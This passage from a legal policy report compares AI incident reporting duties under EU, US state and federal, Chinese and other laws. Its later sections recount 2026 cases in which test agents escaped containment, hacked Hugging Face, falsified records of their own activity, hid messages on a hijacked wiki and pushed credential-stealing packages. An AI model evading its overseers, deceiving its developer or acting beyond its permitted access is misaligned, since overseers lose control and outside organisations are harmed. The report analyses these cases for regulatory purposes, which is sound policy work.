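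The draft also seems inconsistent. The advice to providers in another passage is that a disruption an operator has reported under NIS2 also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. This advice would have little practical value if the provider never had to report such disruptions.

Even a law that binds the provider may be equivalent to the AI Act in only some respects. NIS2 has shorter deadlines, but its reports go to cybersecurity authorities, which do not normally decide whether an AI system stays on the market. Its reporting trigger is also different. Suppose an electricity company builds its own control software, which wrongly switches on a line and kills an engineer without interrupting the supply. The death is probably not reportable under NIS2. If the company's general duties under NIS2 are enough to activate Article 73(9), it is not reportable under Article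 73 either. It would be more sensible to limit the exception to incidents that the other law covers, but the text does not do so.

The same gap could affect a hospital that builds its own ranking tool, since it could be both the tool's provider and an essential entity under NIS2. The draft does not discuss health in this context. A court would probably hesitate to treat NIS2 as equivalent if that meant nobody had to report a patient's death.

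In finance, the draft applies the exception to credit scoring and to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Lenders and insurers would still report breaches of fundamental rights. The draft's examples include a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, and a tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises certain people's premiums.

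The draft leaves its overlap with the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act to later guidance, and the European Commission asked the public for examples of how the regimes interact. Until the Commission issues that guidance, a provider should assume that one event may require reports under several laws. Under the draft, this can also apply to events involving AI in products such as lifts and toys.

### What changed for machinery

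In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws, to avoid overlapping rules. Article 73 therefore does not apply to machinery, as was already the case for cars and aircraft.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a warehouse robot whose AI vision system should stop it when someone steps into its path. The system fails, and the robot kills a worker in Poland. Without the change, the company would have had to report the death under Article 73 once the rules for AI in products took effect. Now its duty to report will depend on what the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.

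Those additions must reflect Article 73 and apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must put them in an annex of health and safety requirements. A duty to report a death to an authority fits awkwardly there, because the annex mainly covers how manufacturers design and build machines. The amendment does not specify who would receive the report or whether the additions must keep the ten-day limit for deaths. If the Commission misses the date, machinery will have no reporting duty specific to AI, although the Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to inform authorities about products that present a risk.

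The change covers only AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. Article 73 would probably still apply to any function of the robot's software that evaluated workers' performance, because Annex III lists that use.

### Harm without a breach, outage or defect

Legislators wrote these triggers for other kinds of failure, so a harmful AI output may meet none of them. Suppose the ranking software is not a medical device, and its model misreads a patient's symptoms. Nobody has gained access to her records, so there is no data breach under the GDPR. The hospital's services have not gone down, so NIS2 probably does not apply. Nobody has attacked the software, so the manufacturer has nothing to report under the Cyber Resilience Act.

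NIS2 and DORA both refer to the "integrity" of data, which in cybersecurity usually means that nobody has improperly altered or corrupted it. A model can produce a false ranking from intact records, though a lawyer could still argue that the false ranking itself compromises integrity. The EU's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers and some other digital businesses include a person's death among the criteria for a significant incident, but the death must result from an event that compromised data or services.

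Device law comes closer, because it covers malfunctions and poor performance without requiring an attack or outage. But a manufacturer that stated in advance that 3% of rankings would be wrong might argue that its software has not malfunctioned if the error rate stays below that. An authority could reply that the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate. NHTSA's order largely avoids this argument, because a serious enough crash triggers a report whether or not the driving system was at fault.

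Whether the Cyber Resilience Act requires a report can therefore depend more on the cause of an incident than on the harm. If an attacker hides an instruction in a referral letter and it causes installed software to rank a patient last, the manufacturer may have to warn a CSIRT within 24 hours, even if a nurse corrects the order in time. The Act does not require a report if the model makes the same mistake without an attack, even if the patient dies.

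## AI reporting laws outside the European Union

The company that trained the model in the hospital case is in California, which has its own law on AI incidents. That law would probably not require anyone to report the German patient's death. It covers catastrophes, deception by models and losses of control, and it applies only to models larger than this one. New York has copied most of the law's definitions. Few other governments outside the EU put any binding duty on developers.

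### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires a "frontier developer" to report incidents, and defines the term as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training the Californian company's model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company must report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels but not to its own state.

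The compute count includes any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that uses 9 × 10¹⁹ operations to adapt someone else's frontier model would therefore probably have no duty to report.

The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

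- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

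A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

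The German patient's death would fit none of the four events even if the model were large enough. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but the term hardly describes a wrong ranking that hospital staff followed. If the same fault killed 60 patients in one night, the death toll would be high enough, but the model would still not have done any of the three things, and negligent killing is not on the list of crimes.

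Only the fourth event is reportable without injury or damage. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is harmed, California does not require a report, while a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to file one. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The law does not require adapters or hospitals to report anything to the developer.

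The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. It applies only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. A start-up that had raised enough money to train a frontier model but had little revenue would still have to report incidents, but it could not be fined for failing to do so.

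SB 53 does not specify where the harm must occur. Read literally, it would require a San Francisco company that lost control of a frontier model to report a resulting death in Germany. The definition of a frontier developer does not require an office in California, so the text also covers foreign companies. A court might be reluctant to apply the law to them, since a US state has limited power to regulate conduct elsewhere. That objection is weaker for a company based in California, which would only have to send a report to a Californian office.

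German authorities would not necessarily learn of such a report. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, and according to CalMatters (2025), even legislators' copies may omit what companies describe as trade secrets. The public will see only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

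### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. The state passed it in 2025 and then replaced most of its text through the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). The new text adopts California's compute threshold, its four kinds of critical safety incident, and its $500 million revenue test for large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and a later one up to $3 million.

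New York's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose engineers find strong signs on 1 March that a model has been deceiving them, and confirm it on 20 March. In New York the report would be due by 4 March. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

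The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can pass it to other government bodies, including the state's attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The office may also write rules requiring further information after an incident.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act addresses territory directly. It covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The condition doesn't depend on where the harm occurs, so a death in Germany could fall under the Act if people in New York also use the model. A Chinese developer's open-weight frontier model would also meet the condition if it ran on a server in Manhattan, perhaps without the developer knowing.

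New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must name three people the authorities can contact, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. A developer that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The contacts serve some of the same practical purpose as the EU's authorised representative, although they need not be in New York.

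California and New York both let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state rule, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Neither state makes the same allowance for foreign law, so a company that had already reported an incident to the EU's AI Office would have to report it again to both states.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has federal reporting rules for medical devices and vehicles, but Congress had not passed a general law on AI incidents by mid-September 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, and none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). No federal law had therefore displaced state reporting laws.

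Several proposals would displace state AI laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A draft under negotiation in the Senate in September would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

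The FRONTIER Act deals with incident reporting most directly. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on 23 July. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The theft of a model's weights would count as such an incident even if nobody was injured, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

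The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting for catastrophic risks. In their summary, the sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt laws already in force. Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

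A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), has a single Republican sponsor and has been in committee since 25 June, according to LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026). It would require a developer to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event has occurred. Many of these events involve no harm, such as a model's attempts to resist shutdown or the discovery that it could materially help people attack critical infrastructure. Near misses would also count if serious harm was likely and only luck or an outsider's action prevented it.

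The bill would also cover companies further down the supply chain than the state laws do. The Secretary would decide which models it covers, using capability or other thresholds. A company that fine-tuned a model past one of these thresholds would have to report. That could include a company that cheaply removed a model's safeguards. The Secretary could investigate outside the United States where the law allows.

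The bill offers developers more protection in return for these broader duties. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate or penalise that company, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. This would reduce the conflict between learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, though a regulator would need its own evidence of any other breach.

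| Law or bill | Who reports | To whom | First report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers, and some companies that modify models | US Secretary of Commerce | 7 days, or sooner if the Secretary requires | Bill in committee |

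### China

China's reporting duties come from separate rules on generative AI and on cybersecurity. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the competent authority. It must also report anyone using the service for illegal activities. The measures set no deadline in hours or days for either report.

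These triggers concern what a model produces and what its users do, not injury. Dangerously wrong medical advice from a chatbot would not clearly count as illegal content. The measures also exclude organisations that do not offer their service to the public in China. If a German hospital builds a ranking tool on a Chinese open-weight model and a patient dies, the measures do not require the model's developer to report the death to the Chinese authorities.

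Under national cybersecurity measures in force since November 2025, companies that run networks in China, or provide services through them, must report incidents above a certain severity. Most have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the authority that supervises them and the police. The cause can be a software defect as well as an attack, so a failure of an AI system could qualify. But the event must damage a network, a system, or its data or applications, and it must meet a high threshold, such as leaking the personal information of more than a million people. A single death after an AI system's wrong output would therefore probably not count.

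Under the same measures, network operators must require their security and maintenance contractors, by contract or similar means, to tell them promptly about incidents. The duty to report stays with the operator in China, even if a contractor abroad notices the problem first.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models. Schwab and colleagues examined how twenty such jurisdictions govern general-purpose AI. The twenty include the EU, counted separately from France and Germany, and others ranging from Japan and the United Kingdom to Kenya and Peru. Five researchers searched laws, regulators' guidance, national strategies and draft bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They relied on the original texts rather than summaries or news reports, and checked their findings on each jurisdiction with an outside expert.

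Their database has 105 records on serious incident reporting. Only 27 are operative provisions, which require or recommend some kind of report. The other 78 are confirmed absences, where the researchers completed their search and found no such provision. There are far more absences than jurisdictions, so most must refer to individual laws or documents rather than whole countries.

Eight jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had no such duty in national law, but EU law applies there.

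Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU that requires providers to report serious AI incidents. Nine of the 27 provisions they examined are addressed to providers. The only three that are binding and in force are Articles 55, 73 and the new 75(1a) of the EU's AI Act. Two more are EU documents that interpret the Act, two are in a Brazilian bill, and the last two are non-binding documents in the UK and Australia. Schwab and colleagues treat Article 73 as in force, although it will probably not bind providers of high-risk systems before December 2027.

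The remaining provisions are often incomplete. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. Only six set a definite period for reporting, while others use words such as "promptly" or leave the deadline to future rules. Only one provision outside the EU sets both a definite period and a consequence, and it applies to Brazilian courts.

The study left out the United States and China, including state laws such as SB 53, so its finding about providers does not extend to them. It also left out defence and national security, companies' voluntary commitments and court rulings. More importantly for the hospital case, it counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks, so "no duty" means no duty under rules of that kind. An ordinary law on medical devices would not appear in the database even if it required a manufacturer to report a death its software caused.

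A second survey also found few working systems. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey measured how prepared countries were and did not assess whether companies were legally required to report incidents.

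### India, Korea, Japan and Brazil

India has five reporting provisions, the most of any jurisdiction in the study outside the EU, but none applies to a provider. Two sets of guidelines rely on an existing duty to report cyber incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, within six hours. India has named AI-assisted attacks among the events that trigger this duty. If attackers used AI to hack a hospital in Mumbai, the hospital might have six hours to report it. A wrong ranking by the Indian company's software would not trigger the duty unless there was also a cyber incident.

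India also has the only binding reporting duty on private companies that Schwab and colleagues found in force outside the EU. Under rules from 2026, online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, must report certain material to the authorities if it involves an offence that another law already requires people to report. A platform that does not act can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The rules set no deadline for reporting. India's plans for a national AI incident database, by contrast, attach no penalty to reporting, to encourage companies to be open.

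South Korea has gone further than the others in regulating developers. Its AI Framework Act and the decree under it put binding obligations on providers of models above a compute threshold, but neither requires them to report serious incidents. The reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which banks and other financial companies should report immediately to their supervisor if an AI incident that could become a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. Covering incidents that "may occur" goes further than the EU's Code of Practice, which leaves developers to judge whether a near miss matters enough to report. However, the guidelines state no consequence for a bank that ignores them.

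A draft notification under Korea's Framework Act could impose a reporting duty on developers of the most powerful models. It was still out for consultation when Schwab and colleagues wrote in August 2026, and they expected it to close only part of the gap.

Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. Its two reporting provisions cover AI that the government buys. Under one, public bodies report AI incidents to another part of the government, and the other applies to their suppliers. If a ministry bought the Indian company's software, the company might have to report a failure to the ministry as a supplier. It would have no such duty if a private hospital in Osaka bought it.

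Brazil's only AI incident reporting rule in force is a 2025 resolution that applies to its courts. They must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and corrective action can follow. A general AI bill would require providers to report incidents and let sectoral authorities set the deadline, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years. Neither the court rule nor any AI law in force would cover a death involving AI in a Brazilian hospital.

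| Country | Who reports | What triggers the report | Period | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Organisations that suffer a cyber incident | AI-assisted attack | 6 hours | Guidelines that rely on an existing duty |
| India | Online intermediaries | Material involving certain offences | None stated | Binding |
| South Korea | Financial companies | AI incident that risks becoming systemic, or the prospect of one | Immediately | Voluntary |
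| Japan | Public bodies and their suppliers | AI incident in government use | None stated | Non-binding guidance |
| Brazil | Courts | Adverse event with generative AI | 72 hours | Binding within the court system |

### Why the duty falls on users

Governments tend to put reporting duties on organisations they already supervise. A Korean financial regulator has a register of banks, regular contact with them and enforcement powers over them, but it has none of these for a developer in California. About four in five of the public bodies in Schwab and colleagues' study existed before they had any role in AI. These bodies can start work without waiting for a new law, but they usually inherit a reporting duty designed for cyberattacks, financial crime or data breaches.

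The organisation that must report then often depends on its suppliers to explain the failure, as the German bank does under DORA. Suppose a Korean bank uses credit software from the Indian company, built on the Californian model, and the software suddenly rejects thousands of creditworthy borrowers. The Korean guidelines do not require either supplier to help the bank find the fault.

If banks in Korea, Israel and India all had the same problem, each would report at most its own part. None of the jurisdictions in the study has a body whose job is to combine reports from different providers and deployers, so there is nowhere to report a fault that is visible only across many of them.

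Some governments may be relying on the EU to regulate developers for them. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed Switzerland's lack of rules to the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. Relying on the EU is reasonable for a small country whose suppliers mostly sell there as well, but it works poorly for incident reports. If the ranking software contributed to a death in Zurich, the AI Act would not require the Indian or the Californian company to tell anyone in Switzerland, just as with a death in Brazil.

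## Voluntary commitments and what companies disclosed in 2026

Where no law requires a report, an authority learns of an AI incident only if someone discloses it voluntarily. Developers have signed several voluntary commitments on sharing information, but most lack a clear trigger, recipient or deadline for reporting. Two incidents with OpenAI's models in 2026 showed what a company discloses in practice. They also led to a dispute over whether EU law covers harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

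### What the commitments promise

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks from their most capable models, "work toward information sharing", and encourage outsiders to find and report faults. If details are too sensitive to publish, the companies should share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as appropriate. The commitments do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

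Reporting an incident to a company's home government may be of little use when the harm occurs abroad. If the Californian company had signed the commitments and its model contributed to the death in the German hospital, the commitments might lead it to inform the US government but would not require it to tell Germany.

Under the Hiroshima code, which the G7 countries issued in October 2023, organisations that develop advanced AI systems should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with industry, governments, civil society and academia. This list is so broad that a company could tell a few researchers and claim to have followed the code. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. Part of the questionnaire covers how companies manage incidents, but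 a company can describe its procedures without mentioning any particular incident.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning from one developer could help another repair the same fault. However, the agreement is between developers, so it gives a hospital or a national authority no right to the same warning.

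Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord in September 2026. The accord commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to analyse whether any law requires it to report an incident, and whether other disclosure is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. If an incident is reportable, OpenAI will inform "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". The framework therefore leaves it to other rules to determine which incidents must be reported, to whom and by when. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with California's law and identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU. A test in an American laboratory could therefore create a reporting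 duty for the Irish company.

After the two incidents described below, OpenAI added a framework specifically for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what people intended. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. If colleagues decide against disclosure, the employee can appeal to senior leadership.

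| Commitment | Addressee | Trigger | Period | Does it cover adapters and deployers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Trusted actors", including home governments | None specific to incidents | None | Only if they sign |
| Hiroshima code | Industry, governments, civil society and academia | "Incidents", without a definition | None | Adapters that develop advanced systems, but not a hospital that only uses one |
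| OECD reporting framework | The OECD, which publishes the answers | None; companies describe their procedures | None tied to an incident | Only if they develop advanced systems and take part |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Other members | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | None announced | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Authorities that the law names | Whatever the law or another commitment makes reportable | As the law requires | No |
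| OpenAI's misalignment framework | The public | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | No |

OpenAI's misalignment framework sets the most specific deadlines, but it would probably not help in the hospital case. A model that misreads a patient's symptoms has made an error, which OpenAI might not consider misalignment. The framework also doesn't require the hospital or the adapter to tell OpenAI anything.

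### The Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during an internal test of their hacking abilities in July 2026. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides most of the dates below.

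| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but does not recognise the wider problem |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
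| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish their own |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, recognised it before the model developer, OpenAI, did. The software developer Willison points out that Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used when it published its notice. It could not have warned OpenAI because it did not know OpenAI was involved. The usual reporting chain did not apply either, since Hugging Face was not the deployer of the models used in the attack and had no supplier to inform.

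In the first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. The dates are consistent with this, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own servers before OpenAI contacted it. A week later, OpenAI said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune (2026).

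OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but neither GovAI nor Herbosch and Bastians give a date. The date matters because the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Code covers attacks by a model, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

### The German wiki

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers had published their findings.

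A group led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The group found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and had kept it hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

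The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains why OpenAI treated the two events differently. The company considered the Hugging Face breach a security incident, with an established procedure to follow. It saw the wiki as another example of misalignment, like those it had already shared. In a post that Gizmodo quotes, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share misalignment incidents.

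The company had already accepted one standard by signing the Code of Practice. But the Code's reporting deadlines depend on specific kinds of harm, and a neglected website full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of them, since nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm.

OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report about the wiki. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this in September but would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. If the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day reporting period began when OpenAI learned of it, weeks before the researchers published, so the report may have been late. If it was not a serious incident, the report was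 voluntary.

The Next Web calls this the first serious incident report since the Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August. If so, the AI Office received the Hugging Face report before that date.

### Did EU law require a report?

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by Küsters for the think tank cep, argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and Küsters adds that the Article 55 duty to report applies to providers of models already on the market. According to Küsters, the model was unreleased and the test was internal, so OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting to the AI Office.

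Herbosch and Bastians think the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that similar incidents may not be. Their Lawfare article, also published as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, depends on the claims that a model on the market was involved and that a cyberattack by a model can be a "serious incident".

The text of Article 2(8) supports the first claim well, because the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, not on whether a test is internal. GPT-5.6 Sol was public from 9 July, and OpenAI's August account describes Sol agents reproducing an exploit and copying private data from Hugging Face after that date. If the release included the EU, the exemption no longer covered tests of Sol. Küsters is right about the research model, but he leaves out Sol, which OpenAI had named in its first statement.

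OpenAI could reply that it tested Sol with fewer safeguards than the public version had. Herbosch and Bastians do not think this matters, because the Act requires developers to test their models against attack. They also argue that once Sol's involvement triggered the duty to report, the report had to cover the research model. Article 55 requires "relevant information", and a report would hardly provide it if it left out the research model, which was the main attacker.

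If the research model had acted alone, Küsters would have the better argument. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so Article 55 would not apply to the research model. Recital 115 mentions a model's "development or use", which supports reporting on testing, but a recital cannot override the Act's articles, and "development" can refer to the further development of a model already on the market.

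The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI intended to keep the models isolated, so an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. A more convincing argument would be that breaking into another company's servers is not testing at all. Even if that argument succeeded, Article 55 would apply only if the model were on the market.

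The second claim is weaker because none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident clearly occurred. Nobody was hurt, and Herbosch and Bastians do not consider Hugging Face critical infrastructure under EU law. They find no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights on the public record. Serious harm to property is the closest category, but "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

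Herbosch and Bastians rely on the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, which extend the definition of a serious incident to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of a secure environment, so a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice has similar wording and treats large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk. As evidence that the breach was serious, Herbosch and Bastians note that about 700 agents took part and that some falsified records of their own activity.

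This reading fits the purpose of the reporting duty, because the AI Office needs to know when a model attacks outsiders. EU courts consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording. However, neither the guidelines nor the Code can change the Act's definition, and a court might hold that a breach without the listed harms is not a serious incident. The argument is therefore stronger against a signatory such as OpenAI, which has agreed to report such breaches, than against a developer that has not signed.

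The Hugging Face breach probably had to be reported, but only because one of the models was already public and the Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly. A breach by unreleased models alone would probably not have had to be reported, even if it had done the same damage. This gives developers a reason to interpret the reporting duty narrowly when they test models they never plan to sell.

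Other incidents suggest a real risk that companies will stay silent. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, according to Herbosch and Bastians. In June, an agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it reported the breach.

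Public databases do not settle such disputes. The OECD's incident monitor classifies the Hugging Face breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, contrary to Herbosch and Bastians's reading of EU law. But the explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* is AI-generated, and the OECD warns on the site that entries do not represent its official views.

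### Why California did not require a report

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so the only SB 53 trigger that might have applied was a model deceiving its own developer.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds each part of that trigger uncertain. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but in July it was not clear whether they had tried to hide this. The falsified records that Herbosch and Bastians describe make deception more plausible. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, so that exclusion probably did not apply. The hardest part to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think that an incident with no physical injury and limited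 financial harm falls far short of the mass casualties or vast damage that the law is meant to address.

Public data also do not show whether the research model exceeded the law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as LawAI points out. If it did not, its actions alone could not have triggered a report, whatever damage they caused.

According to LawAI, SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date of the incident, the reason the law covers it, a brief description of the events, and whether the developer was using the model internally. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already provided more than a mandatory report would have required.

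California's Executive Order N-9-26 has since directed a state agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents in state law, one that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. The state's attorney general is also reportedly investigating the breach, and can do so without first receiving a report from OpenAI.

### The Commission asks for more

The Commission first used its new powers under the AI Act in late August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name them publicly.

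By 9 October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). An Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent the requests because it thought the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

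Uuk writes that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and where they affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and OpenAI had missed the significance of its agents' activity for weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

These questions are not yet a formal investigation, although Fischer and Presta describe them as one. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to people cited by Bloomberg (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

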